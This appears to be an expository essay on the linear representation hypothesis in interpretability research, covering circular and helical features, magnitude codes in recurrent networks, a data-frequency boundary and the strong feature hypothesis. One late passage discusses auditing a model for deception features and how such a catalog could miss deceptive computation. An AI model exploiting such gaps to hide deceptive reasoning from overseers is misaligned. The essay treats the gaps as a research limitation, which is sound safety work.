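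They scored each change by the model's logit for the old answer minus its logit for the new one, so a negative score means the model has switched. In the early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average score on the days was −2.58. A probe fitted within the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which was not trained on this task, scored −2.01. This probe also worked better at a different layer. Applied to layer 6 without refitting, it scored −2.32, while the ordinary probe from layer 8 scored 0.03 and so had no useful effect.

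Changing the circle also usually worked better than swapping all five leading dimensions, but the comparison was unfair because the circle method replaced the rest of the activation with its average. The five-dimensional swap left the rest unchanged, so it might still have contained another copy of the information about the old day.

A bigger difficulty is that the model could have seven one-dimensional day features that happen to lie in a plane. Moving the activation from Monday's point to Thursday's would then switch one feature off and the other on, with the same result. Engels and colleagues also tried points that no day occupies, with radii from 0 to 2 and a hundred angles, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle. But if the model took a separate reading for each day and chose the day with the largest, its choice would also depend only on the angle, because at radius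 *r* and angle θ the reading for a day at angle $\theta_k$ is $r\cos(\theta-\theta_k)$. Engels and colleagues leave open whether models use such representations "in ways that necessitate the representations are non-linear".

Their analysis of the answers is more telling. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, they subtracted everything that the starting day and the duration could each predict separately. The remainder formed a clear circle, in the order of the answers. If the model had only represented the two inputs separately, there would have been no circle.

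### What the circles refuted

The original title, "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", was based on a reading of the hypothesis in which every representation is a one-dimensional line, which makes the circles a counterexample. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, accepted the result as a "clear and convincing existence proof" of nonlinear representations.

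Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024. He conceded that the definition from 2022 had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second was the one he cared about. It consists of two properties, and with *R* for the representation, one can write them as

$$R(f \text{ and } g) = R(f) + R(g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(f \text{ at } c \text{ times the intensity}) = c\,R(f).$$

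He calls these properties composition as addition and intensity as scaling. A circular feature can have both. Each day of the week has a ray that starts at the zero point, and moving outward along Monday's ray makes the activation represent Monday more strongly. Changing the angle moves the activation to another day. Probing and steering still work because each uses a single ray.

Olah expected most interpretability research to adapt to multidimensional features with little change. If either property failed, though, he thought it would be "back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

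The paper's title changed too. Engels, Michaud and colleagues presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2025 as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and in the conclusion they now describe a refinement to the one-dimensional hypothesis.

Elhage and colleagues had already referred readers to an appendix about multidimensional features in 2022, so Olah was not entirely changing the criteria after the fact. But Anthropic never published that appendix, as Olah admits, so nobody can check which features it would have allowed.

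Olah cited Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* in defense of changing definitions. One character in the book redefines "polyhedron" to exclude every awkward solid, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Olah instead widened his definition to include features with more than one dimension. A wider claim rules out less, so whether the hypothesis is falsifiable depends largely on whether his two properties exclude anything.

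Olah's rays at least have consequences we can look for. In GPT-2's calendar groups, the dimension with the most variation turned out to be an intensity that sets the radius of the circle. This makes the whole shape roughly a cone, which is what rays would produce. The fit is encouraging, but it doesn't count as a successful prediction because the circles were public before Olah wrote.

Researchers still disagree about what the hypothesis forbids. Lee and colleagues (2026) list circles and spirals as counterexamples to the strong version. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hypothesis compatible with meaning encoded in angles, as long as intensity scales linearly. These positions don't contradict each other, because the strong version requires features to be directions and Olah's version doesn't. If a model uses the day of the week as a single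 variable, the circles refute the strong version but not Olah's.

### The identity matrix

The revised claim becomes empty if a feature may have any number of dimensions. A feature with *k* dimensions contributes $U_f z_f(x)$ to the activation. Now choose a single feature with *k* = *d*, the number of dimensions of the activation space. Let its values be the activation itself, $z(x) = h(x)$, and let its matrix be the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every vector unchanged. Then

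$$h(x) = I\,h(x).$$

If a feature can have any number of dimensions, the whole activation can count as a single feature. This holds for every input and every network, trained or untrained, so no observation could count against the hypothesis. Olah's two properties, that features combine by addition and that scaling represents intensity, don't rule this out by themselves. There is no second feature to add, and one can define intensity as the activation's length, $\|h\|$, so that every activation is its intensity times a point on the unit sphere.

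Interventions have the same problem. If *P* picks out the subspace to be swapped and *g* is the rest of the network, an interchange intervention gives the output

$$g\big((I-P)\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

If the subspace is the whole space, *P* = *I* and the output is $g(h_{\text{source}})$, the network's ordinary output for the source. The intervention then always succeeds, as distributed alignment search also would if it could swap every coordinate. Engels and colleagues note the identity matrix case in an appendix, and their experiments treat replacing the whole activation as the upper limit. Their result on the circle is informative because intervening on only two dimensions came close to that limit.

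### A limit on the number of dimensions

Capping *k*, the number of dimensions a feature can have, does not by itself make the hypothesis falsifiable. With a cap of two, any activation of 4,096 numbers can be split into 2,048 pairs, each counted as a two-dimensional feature. These features add up to the activation exactly, and their planes are perpendicular. A cap makes the hypothesis testable when the variable is named first. For example, the claim that the day of the week occupies two dimensions at layer 8 of Mistral 7B could easily have been false.

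Engels and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect features to have few dimensions. The more dimensions each feature may have, the fewer nearly perpendicular features their proof can guarantee. If the constants in their formulas are equal, a layer with room for a trillion directions is guaranteed room for only about 500 planes. They also prove a much higher upper bound, so real layers may have room for far more planes.

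Numbers are a harder test of a cap than weekdays. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B as they added numbers from 0 to 99. They modeled the activation for the number *a* as a fixed matrix *C* times a list of nine functions:

$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^{\top}.$$

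The first entry grows along a line while the others go around circles, so the numbers lie on a kind of helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the period of 2 tracks whether the number is even. (For whole numbers the sine with period 2 is always zero, so there are really eight functions.)

They then changed the number in GPT-J's prompts and tried to restore the original answer by inserting either the original activation or an approximation to it. The table gives the resulting increase in the raw score of the original answer, at the best layer for each method:

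| Task | Whole activation | Nine leading dimensions | Helix | Polynomial with nine terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| *a* modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the whole activation, compared with 73% for the nine dimensions in which the activations vary most. This is a good result for a shape specified by a formula. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix does worse, recovering 66% compared with 85% for the leading dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models' representation of numbers may have further structure that the helix misses.

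A defender could add periods until the helix succeeds on every task. But 100 suitable waves can reproduce any arrangement of 100 numbers, so the claim that numbers lie on a generalized helix would again rule nothing out. Kantamneni and Tegmark guarded against this by fitting the same nine functions to the numbers in a shuffled order. The shuffled helix had no causal effect, which shows that a fit with nine functions can fail. They also found that numbers left out of the fit fell in sensible positions between the others. Any claim about a curved feature should come with tests like these.

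They present the helix as further evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. But their formula is a sum of nine fixed directions, each multiplied by a number. If "the cosine of *a* with period 10" can count as a feature, then each term can be its own one-dimensional feature, and the helix satisfies even a cap of one dimension. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, noting that one can view nonlinear representations as linear ones with "more exotic features". A cap on dimensions therefore needs a rule about which variables count as features, just as the one-dimensional claim does.

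### Perpendicular and irreducible features

Another possible restriction is that different features must occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. Olah derives this from composition as addition, though he says in a note that it is sufficient but not strictly necessary. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where it clearly isn't necessary.

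Researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained a small network to compress each list into, for instance, 1,000 numbers. The network has a fixed vector for each word, and its activation is the sum of the vectors for the words present, so each word is a one-dimensional linear feature by construction. The twelve month vectors still formed a circle in calendar order. January appears near February and December more often than near August, and the network saves space by giving similar vectors to words that occur together. This would explain the calendar order, which random packing couldn't account for.

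"Christmas" ended up near "December" for the same reason, since the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder could recover them with 98% of the variance explained. A rule that features must be nearly perpendicular seems wrong, because it would disqualify a representation that is linear by design.

This also weakens the evidence from irreducibility. Given one month at a time, the network would produce a ring of twelve points, and in the plane of that ring the two indices would presumably score it much as they score GPT-2's. But the network only reconstructs lists of words and never does calendar arithmetic. A feature can therefore look irreducible in the plane that a researcher plots even though the network treats it as twelve separate words. As the network was given more dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular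 and the circle faded, while rarer Roman numerals kept their order for longer.

The indices also depend on which texts a researcher uses. If the texts mention only Monday and Thursday, the points for those two days lie on a line and the week appears one-dimensional.

Applied strictly, the statistical approach leads back to the identity matrix. In the version of superposition that Engels and colleagues propose, features that are active together must be independent. December and Christmas are not independent, so they would have to merge into a larger feature. That feature would be statistically dependent on snow and presents, so they would have to join it too, and so on through much of the vocabulary. To prevent this, researchers have to state in advance how much dependence is acceptable.

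Engels and colleagues mention an alternative, which defines a representation by the smallest subspace in which swapping always gives the right answer on a chosen set of prompts. The whole space passes the swapping test, but it isn't the smallest such subspace if two dimensions also pass. Engels and colleagues preferred the statistical definition because it let them search without choosing a task. But the alternative looks better for deciding whether a network uses a two-dimensional feature, because having to name the task is then an advantage.

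### Scaling that changes only intensity

Olah's second property is the most demanding part of his revision, and it can favor one description over another. Suppose we describe Tuesday as two one-dimensional features, a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78. Doubling the cosine gives about 1.25, which isn't the cosine of any angle. If we treat the pair as one two-dimensional feature, doubling both numbers keeps the angle the same and gives a more intense Tuesday, which is a reason to prefer the two-dimensional description.

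Other features don't fit so easily. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to predict whether one American city lies north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east of another. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities, again explaining 98% of the variance. When the researchers kept only the two coordinate directions and averaged out the rest, the network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. Removing those two directions instead cut it to 22.4%, about the level of guessing.

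Scaling a city's coordinates on this map changes its location rather than its strength. If the zero point is somewhere in the middle of the country, doubling Seattle's coordinates gives a point in the Gulf of Alaska. Yet the original formula describes exactly this, a coordinate times a direction, and Lee and colleagues list latitude and longitude in LLaMA-2 among the standard examples of linear representation. Olah's revision is therefore stricter than the old definition in one respect, and it may exclude some of the hypothesis's best evidence. Prieto and colleagues suggest that features like latitude and longitude may conflict with mathematical linearity or be an exception to it.

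The property that scaling a feature changes only its intensity is meaningful only if researchers say, for each variable, what its intensity is and how they would measure it without looking at the activation's length. If a defender treats latitude as its own intensity, doubling it does change only the intensity, but the same is then true of any number multiplied by a direction, so the property excludes nothing.

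In the two-circle example, French texts lie twice as far from the origin as the others. If the radius is treated as intensity, the two circles become one two-dimensional feature that French texts have at double strength. Both of Olah's properties hold, so the textbook example of a nonlinear representation would qualify as linear, as would any network that stores information in an activation's magnitude.

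Olah considered preventing this by adding a third property, that a linear function should recover the intensity up to some noise. No linear function can recover the radius from the two circles, but on a cone like GPT-2's, the position along the axis gives it. He was unsure whether the property belonged in the definition, but the definition seems too permissive without it.

Composition as addition has done better on curved features so far. Kantamneni and Tegmark could model GPT-J's activation at the last position of an addition problem as the sum of three helices, one each for *a*, *b* and their total. At some layers, the helix for the total, which uses nine functions, fitted better than the 27 leading dimensions. But their interventions replaced one number with another without varying how strongly the model represented a number, so they didn't test intensity as scaling.

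It isn't obvious what a weaker activation would mean for a property that doesn't come in degrees, such as being the number 7. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* suggests that, for such properties, the size of the activation reflects how strongly the input indicates the property. Months would be convenient for testing this, because "May" and "March" have other meanings. As the context makes it less likely that "May" is a month, its activation should move towards the zero point and keep the same angle. If the angle shifted towards August instead, intensity as scaling would have failed for months.

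## Limiting the claim to some features, models or data

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can accept a counterexample and narrow the claim instead of redefining features. They might say that features are directions only in large networks, only in transformers, or only when they concern things that appear often in the training data. A limited claim can still be useful. Hooke's law says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. The law fails once the force is large enough, but engineers can measure where that happens for a given spring and rely on the law below that point. They couldn't rely on a law that applied only to whichever springs turned out to follow it.

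A good case for testing such limits comes from small recurrent networks, which seem to store a symbol's position in a sequence by magnitude.

### Nine symbols in one state

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and stores all the information it retains in a single list of numbers, called its state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained these networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. Each network read the whole sequence, then had to reproduce it from its state, receiving each symbol it output as its next input. The networks with 48 units got 95% of sequences exactly right, those with 64 units got 97%, and the larger ones made almost no mistakes.

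Csordás and colleagues first tested the hypothesis that the network's state has a separate linear subspace for each position. They used a version of distributed alignment search that also learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. Suppose the base sequence is "k d m c" and the source is "b p a r". If the hypothesis is right, swapping in the source's coordinates for positions 1 and 3 should make the network output "b d a c". The swap worked well in networks with 512 or 1,024 units and never in those with 48 or 64.

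The second hypothesis was that the state stores neighboring symbols as pairs, so that "b d a c" becomes "bd", "da" and "ac". Pairs would suit a network that receives its own output, since after producing "d" it could find the pair that begins with "d" and output "a". Pairs alone would not be enough for sequences with repeated symbols. Swapping pairs worked in networks with 256 units or more and about half the time with 128, but it failed in the two smallest sizes. That failure also counts against the first hypothesis, because swapping pairs would have worked if each position had its own subspace.

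The third hypothesis came from looking at the networks' gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state. In a network with 1,024 units, individual gates shut sharply at different positions, which left each symbol in its own group of units. In a network with 64 units, the gates all closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the symbols lie in layers of different sizes. To test it, they learned a vector $E$ for each symbol and a list of scales $s_j$ for each position $j$. They then replaced symbol *a* with symbol *b* at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference,

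$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_b - E_a),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and the scales follow a formula dominated by exponential decay. The table gives the share of successful interventions under each hypothesis:

| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
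| A scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Success in the bottom row doesn't prove that a network uses magnitude, because changing the scale worked even in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mixture of decaying scales can imitate gates that shut one after another. More flexible methods can also succeed without proving what a network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that nonlinear maps between a network and a proposed algorithm scored almost perfectly throughout the network's training, whereas the scores of linear maps followed the network's performance more closely.

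The case for a magnitude code in the small networks therefore depends on the other results too. With 64 units, a linear probe scored 0.01 and a nonlinear probe that predicted the whole sequence at once scored 0.04. A probe that identified the strongest symbol, subtracted it at the appropriate scale and then looked for the next scored 0.97. Removing the exponential decay from the intervention reduced its success rate from 87% to 21%.

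### A code like decimal digits

Decimal numbers work in much the same way. The number 3.72 is a sum of scaled digits,

$$3.72 = 3 \times 1 + 7 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.01.$$

Someone who knows a digit's current value can easily change it. Adding 0.1 × (5 − 7) to 3.72 changes the 7 to a 5, which gives 3.52. Csordás and colleagues performed the same operation when they added a scaled difference to the state.

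No linear function $ax + b$ returns the second digit of every number $x$, because the first digit has a larger effect on the total and has to be removed first. For example, a function that returns 7 for 3.72 and 8 for 3.82 must have *a* = 10 and *b* = −30.2, but it then returns 17 for 4.72, whose second digit is 7.

In the network, each symbol has a vector instead of a digit, and the scale marks its position. Csordás and colleagues also built a toy network in which each symbol enters at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. After the sequence "b d a", its state is

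$$h = E_b + 0.4\,E_d + 0.16\,E_a.$$

The scales of the later symbols always add up to less than 0.67 times the current symbol's scale, so the current symbol dominates. The network outputs "b", receives it as input and subtracts it, which leaves "d" as the strongest symbol. The network can recover even the ninth symbol, whose scale is about 0.0007, in this way. All five versions the researchers trained repeated their test sequences perfectly.

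### What the counterexample refutes

The encoding is additive, since the state is a sum of vectors, but different positions don't get different directions. The network must use the feature "the second symbol is *d*", because it has to output that symbol second. However, $E_d$ points the same way wherever *d* occurs, so a reading along it can't distinguish a *d* in second place from one in first or third. This refutes the strong version for these networks, as well as the claim that a linear probe can read every feature they use.

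A defender might count "*d* is first" and "*d* is second" as separate yes-or-no features, with the vectors $E_d$ and $0.4E_d$. The 2022 formula then holds exactly, and features still combine by addition, as Olah requires. But Olah also requires that scaling a feature change only its intensity. This requirement fails, because scaling the vector for "*d* is first" by 0.4 gives the vector for "*d* is second".

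In the trained networks, unlike in this toy example, the learned scales can decay at different rates in different units, so the vectors for *d* in first and second place may not be exactly parallel. A defender of the hypothesis could say that each position has its own direction and that interference makes the directions hard to read. That would support additive encoding, which was not in doubt, but the linear probe's score of 0.01 would still count against linear accessibility.

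The onion result leaves the weak version intact, as any counterexample would. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) falls back on a similar claim. Citing the onion result as part of its evidence, it calls a demanding form of the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but maintains that directions approximate some human-interpretable features. The conclusion about transformers may be right, but the onion result can't support it directly, because Csordás and colleagues studied only recurrent networks.

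### An artificial task and an unfashionable network

The magnitude code could be a product of the artificial task, because random symbols have no structure for a network to exploit. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, tested this in an LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, which had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words one speech sound at a time. They edited the network's state to replace one sound in a word and counted how often it then produced exactly the intended word. When the edit should have turned a real word into an invented one, the success rate was 0.000 for edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position and 0.631 for edits that used the onion formula.

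The best result, 0.723, came from a modified code in which each sound's vector shrinks and rotates as its position advances. This code partly adopts the idea that positions have directions. The changes that the same sound makes to the state are almost perpendicular when the positions are far apart, but neighboring positions overlap too much for separate subspaces to work.

Csordás and colleagues had suspected that LSTMs would also benefit from magnitude codes, and this prediction was roughly right. The result makes the "artificial task" reply much weaker. It doesn't weaken the reply about size, because the LSTM had 128 units and its designers deliberately chose the smallest network that could repeat every training word.

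Limiting the claim to transformers is a more serious proposal, since most current language models are transformers and there is reason to expect them to differ from recurrent networks. A transformer can access every earlier position, while a recurrent network has to compress the whole sequence into one state. The magnitude code solves this compression problem, which transformers mostly don't have. If this limit is right, magnitude codes should be more common in state-space models, a newer type of language model that also relies on a fixed-size state. Csordás and colleagues expect such codes there but haven't tested for them.

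A weaker argument for exempting transformers is that they repeatedly apply layer normalization, which rescales each activation to a standard size and so might seem to erase information stored in magnitudes. An onion code survives this because it depends on the relative sizes of the symbols. Rescaling $E_b + 0.4E_d$ leaves *b* two and a half times as strong as *d*, which preserves their order. The subtracting probe that scored 0.97 included a layer normalization step.

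*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that the magnitude of a transformer's activation partly encodes parse depth, or how deeply a word is nested in the grammar of its sentence. It presents this as a working hypothesis, which may not apply to models with a different kind of normalization. This is not enough evidence to conclude that transformers use something like the onion code, or to rule it out.

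### Given enough dimensions

Given the table, the most natural way to limit the claim is to say that networks represent features as directions when they have enough dimensions. Csordás and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations (their paper says 300), and that many directions are hard to keep apart in 64 dimensions, whereas a magnitude code needs only 30 directions.

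The qualifier "given enough dimensions" currently makes the claim impossible to falsify, because a defender can always say that a network with a magnitude code is too small. To make the claim testable, someone would have to calculate how many dimensions are enough before looking at the activations. Garg and colleagues' bounds suggest a way to do this, since the width that linear probes need grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. Doubling the maximum sequence length to 18 should then roughly quadruple the width at which linear codes appear. The growth might be slower here, because each position holds exactly one symbol, while the bounds allow any combination of features. But someone could still fix a prediction in advance and train the networks to test it.

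The simplest form of the limit has a problem, however. If a probe only has to pick the symbol with the highest reading, two dimensions per position are enough in principle, because thirty symbols can be arranged around a circle so that each has the highest reading along its own direction. Nine positions therefore need as few as 18 dimensions, and 64 units provide about seven per position. The symbols would be close together in two dimensions, but seven should leave enough room between them.

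An experiment by Csordás and colleagues confirms that networks with 64 units have room for a mostly linear code. They trained networks of the same size on the same task but gave them blank inputs, instead of their own previous outputs, while they repeated the sequence. These networks also solved the task. In the table, "with feedback" means that the network received its own outputs:

| Test on networks with 64 units | With feedback | Without feedback |
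|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Swapping subspaces for pairs | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Changing the scale | 0.87 | 0.41 |

The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Feedback also matters, because a network with a magnitude code has to subtract each symbol after producing it, and the output it receives as feedback identifies which symbol to subtract. Without feedback, networks with 64 units learned another solution, but performance began to suffer at 48 units.

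A better limit would be that recurrent networks store positions or pairs in separate subspaces unless they have a small state and also receive their own output. This limit has consequences beyond the results it explains, so it is not just a condition added to save the claim. As Csordás and colleagues point out, a magnitude code suits a network that reads out a sequence in a fixed order, but it can't provide access to an arbitrary position on demand. One test would be to train a network with 64 units and feedback to return the symbol at whichever position the user asks for, such as the sixth symbol first. If the proposed explanation is right, the magnitude code should disappear, even though the network is no larger. If the network learned the task and still used that code, the explanation would be wrong.

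It also isn't clear that large language models have enough dimensions for the number of features they store. They are far bigger than these networks, but Csordás and colleagues note that they also have far more features to store relative to the width of their activations. Anyone who defends the hypothesis by arguing that these models have enough dimensions would need a count of those features, which nobody has.

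### Word analogies and the trouble with averages

Researchers have been arguing about the limits of linear structure since the word analogies of 2013. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe scores of 75% and under 30%, but these come from different papers. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) found an even larger difference using a single set of GloVe vectors, trained on five billion words. The vectors scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on the paper's new one.

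The older test's choice of questions had inflated the vectors' scores. More than half of its questions about meaning concerned capitals and their countries, which word vectors handle well. The new test has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Another set of vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts, answered up to 79% of the questions about capitals and 71% of those about regular plurals, but none of those about animals and their shelters ("fox" and "den"). A defender who had cited the 80% as evidence for linearity in general would have had to list exceptions.

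More dimensions didn't reliably help either. When Gladkova and colleagues increased the size of the count-based vectors from 100 to 1,200 dimensions, accuracy kept improving for 47.5% of the relations but not for another 40%, many of which peaked earlier and then declined. These vectors came from a matrix calculation, so the result doesn't show how a trained network would use extra dimensions, but it does suggest that we can't safely assume the hypothesis would hold "given enough dimensions".

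One could try to replace the list of exceptions with a rule. For instance, a symmetric relation shouldn't have a direction, because the vector from "sofa" to "couch" is the negative of the vector from "couch" to "sofa", and a nonzero vector can't equal its own negative. This rule predicts that synonyms and antonyms should do worse than one-way relations such as that between "plum" and "fruit". But the count-based vectors did better on them, with up to 19% accuracy on exact synonyms and 33% on opposites like "up" and "down", compared with at most 11% on relations between a thing and its category. Perhaps the method often found the right answer just because it was the nearest word, in which case high accuracy isn't evidence of a shared direction. Either way, the rule led to a prediction that the test could contradict, which a list of exceptions doesn't do.

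### A boundary in the training data

Researchers can use a boundary condition to predict results in cases they haven't examined, whereas an exception covers only the case that failed. Saying that the hypothesis doesn't apply to stars and their constellations is an exception. Limiting it to facts that appear often enough in the training data sets a boundary condition, provided that someone specifies the required frequency.

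Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured such a boundary for 24 factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. They weren't looking for a direction for each feature. They asked whether one linear map could stand in for most of the model's computation,

$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

where *s* is the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer and *o* is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). For each relation, they estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the model switched to the intended answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar". They called this share the causality of the map.

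Causality correlated (0.82) with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. It averaged above 0.9 once that number exceeded roughly 1,000 for the language model OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Copies of the two OLMo models saved during training showed that relations that passed the threshold early also tended to have good linear maps early. This makes it less likely that the maps improve only because the model gets better overall.

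Stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the causality of the linear map was just 44%. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. On its own, this result would be a candidate counterexample to linearity, but one could have predicted it from the frequency boundary. The same is true of the relation between companies and their chief executives, which Lee and colleagues list among the rare relations for which no linear representation was found.

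Merullo and colleagues also tested the boundary outside the data used to find it. They trained a statistical model to estimate word frequencies from the quality of the linear maps in OLMo-7B, then applied it to GPT-J, using relations left out of its training. Its estimates of how often the object appeared in the training data were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on GPT-J's own probabilities and accuracy and 31% for always guessing the average. But the boundary is about how often the subject and object appear together, and estimates of that number were barely better than always guessing the average. Some estimates were also far off, such as about 975,000 appearances for "Boötes", the constellation of the star Arcturus, when the true number was 2,817.

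The boundary is also unsettled for other reasons. The threshold differs across the three models, and Merullo and colleagues can't tell from so few how it depends on model size, so they can't yet predict it for a new model. They also describe the boundary in two ways. In the abstract, they say that linear maps form consistently "but not exclusively" above the threshold, so rare relations may have them too. In the conclusion, they say that relations below the threshold won't have them. A rare relation with an excellent linear map would refute the second statement but not the first.

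Both statements would be hard to defend if a relation's subjects and objects appeared together 50,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data and the linear map still failed. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, except that stars and their constellations appear together 20 times in the first copy's text and 5,000 times in the second's. If frequency determines whether a good linear map forms, only the second copy should develop one for stars and their constellations.

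## The claim that all computation runs on linear features

Limiting the linear representation hypothesis to common facts or large networks makes it easier to defend, but some research plans depend on a much stronger version. In the 2024 essay that separated the strong version from the weak one, Lewis Smith added to the strong version the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. He called the combination the strong feature hypothesis. If it holds, a large enough catalog of directions and their meanings would completely describe the network.

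Such a catalog matters because of a proposal for checking whether a model is safe. Researchers would list all of the model's features and confirm that none represents something dangerous, such as a plan to deceive the user. Smith finds this proposal in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) and in a 2023 essay by Chris Olah. Researchers who find a direction for deception, and show that it changes what the model does, have learned something even if most of the model works in some other way. But not finding one rules out deception only if the catalog contains everything the model acts on.

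Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, doubts that many people would defend the strong feature hypothesis if someone spelled it out. He thinks they rely on it anyway, much as economists use theories that assume people are rational while knowing that they often aren't. For instance, researchers rate sparse autoencoders by how many of their directions someone can interpret from only the texts that activate them, which assumes that the directions should be interpretable in this way.

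### Colored shapes and labradors

Smith first questions the idea of a single meaning. It isn't obvious whether "dog" is one concept or a collection of breeds, or whether a catalog should list dogs, greyhounds or both. A larger dictionary can't settle this, because a large enough dictionary could store a separate entry for every activation in the data.

One of his examples is a network that represents colored shapes by adding a color vector to a shape vector. Suppose that there are three colors and three shapes, and that their vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular. A dictionary with six entries can rebuild every activation exactly by using one color and one shape. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each colored shape, can also do it exactly. But sparse autoencoders pay a penalty for the total amount of the entries they use, and here the penalties are

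$$\text{six entries: } 1 + 1 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{nine entries: } \sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41.$$

Training therefore favors the nine combinations over the six parts that the network uses. If the training data contained no green squares, the dictionary of parts could still rebuild one, but the dictionary of combinations couldn't. It can only add entries together, and each of its green entries also includes a circle or a triangle.

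Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also seemed to become narrower as the dictionary grew.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows a different problem with small dictionaries. An optimal dictionary with an entry for "dog" but none for "labrador" has to mix the labrador direction into the dog entry, even if the network keeps the two perpendicular. If both directions have length 1 and one dog in five is a labrador, the single direction that best fits all the dogs is tilted about 13 degrees from "dog" towards "labrador". This entry would look like a dog feature to anyone who inspected the texts that activate it, but steering with it would produce slightly too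 many labradors.

The network is perfectly linear in both invented examples, so they count against the catalog but not against the strong version. A defender could say that the right units are the ones later layers read separately, so color is a unit if some later layer responds to color regardless of shape. That seems right, but it means nobody can compile the catalog from activations alone.

### Variables that make sense only inside the program

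A program that repeats a step five times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but this counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Smith argues that a network could store such a variable as a direction, which would satisfy the strong version, but that nobody could work out what the direction means from the texts that activate it. He thinks it would be surprising if every variable in a large network described something in the text, though he doesn't claim that anyone has found such a counter.

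Ameisen and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem with arithmetic. From example texts alone, they took one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku to represent sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, they saw that it responded to inputs where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which always add up to a number ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could check every addition in that range. They couldn't check every possible input for features related to, say, refusing a request.

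Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. A defender of the strong feature hypothesis can accept this and define each entry in the catalog of features by its role in the computation. But then people couldn't understand any entry without understanding others, and the catalog was appealing because they could check its entries one at a time.

### Knowledge that no feature stores

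Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who disputes the assumption that computation requires representation in his essay "Styles of Mental Representation". A spreadsheet cell containing a price represents the price explicitly. Dennett argues that a system can also represent something tacitly, by reliably behaving in a way that fits it, even if no part of the system explicitly represents it.

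Smith applies this to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose AlphaZero chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better expected result. The program in some sense represents A as better, and a variable somewhere must record the choice. But the reason for the choice may appear only in the search as a whole.

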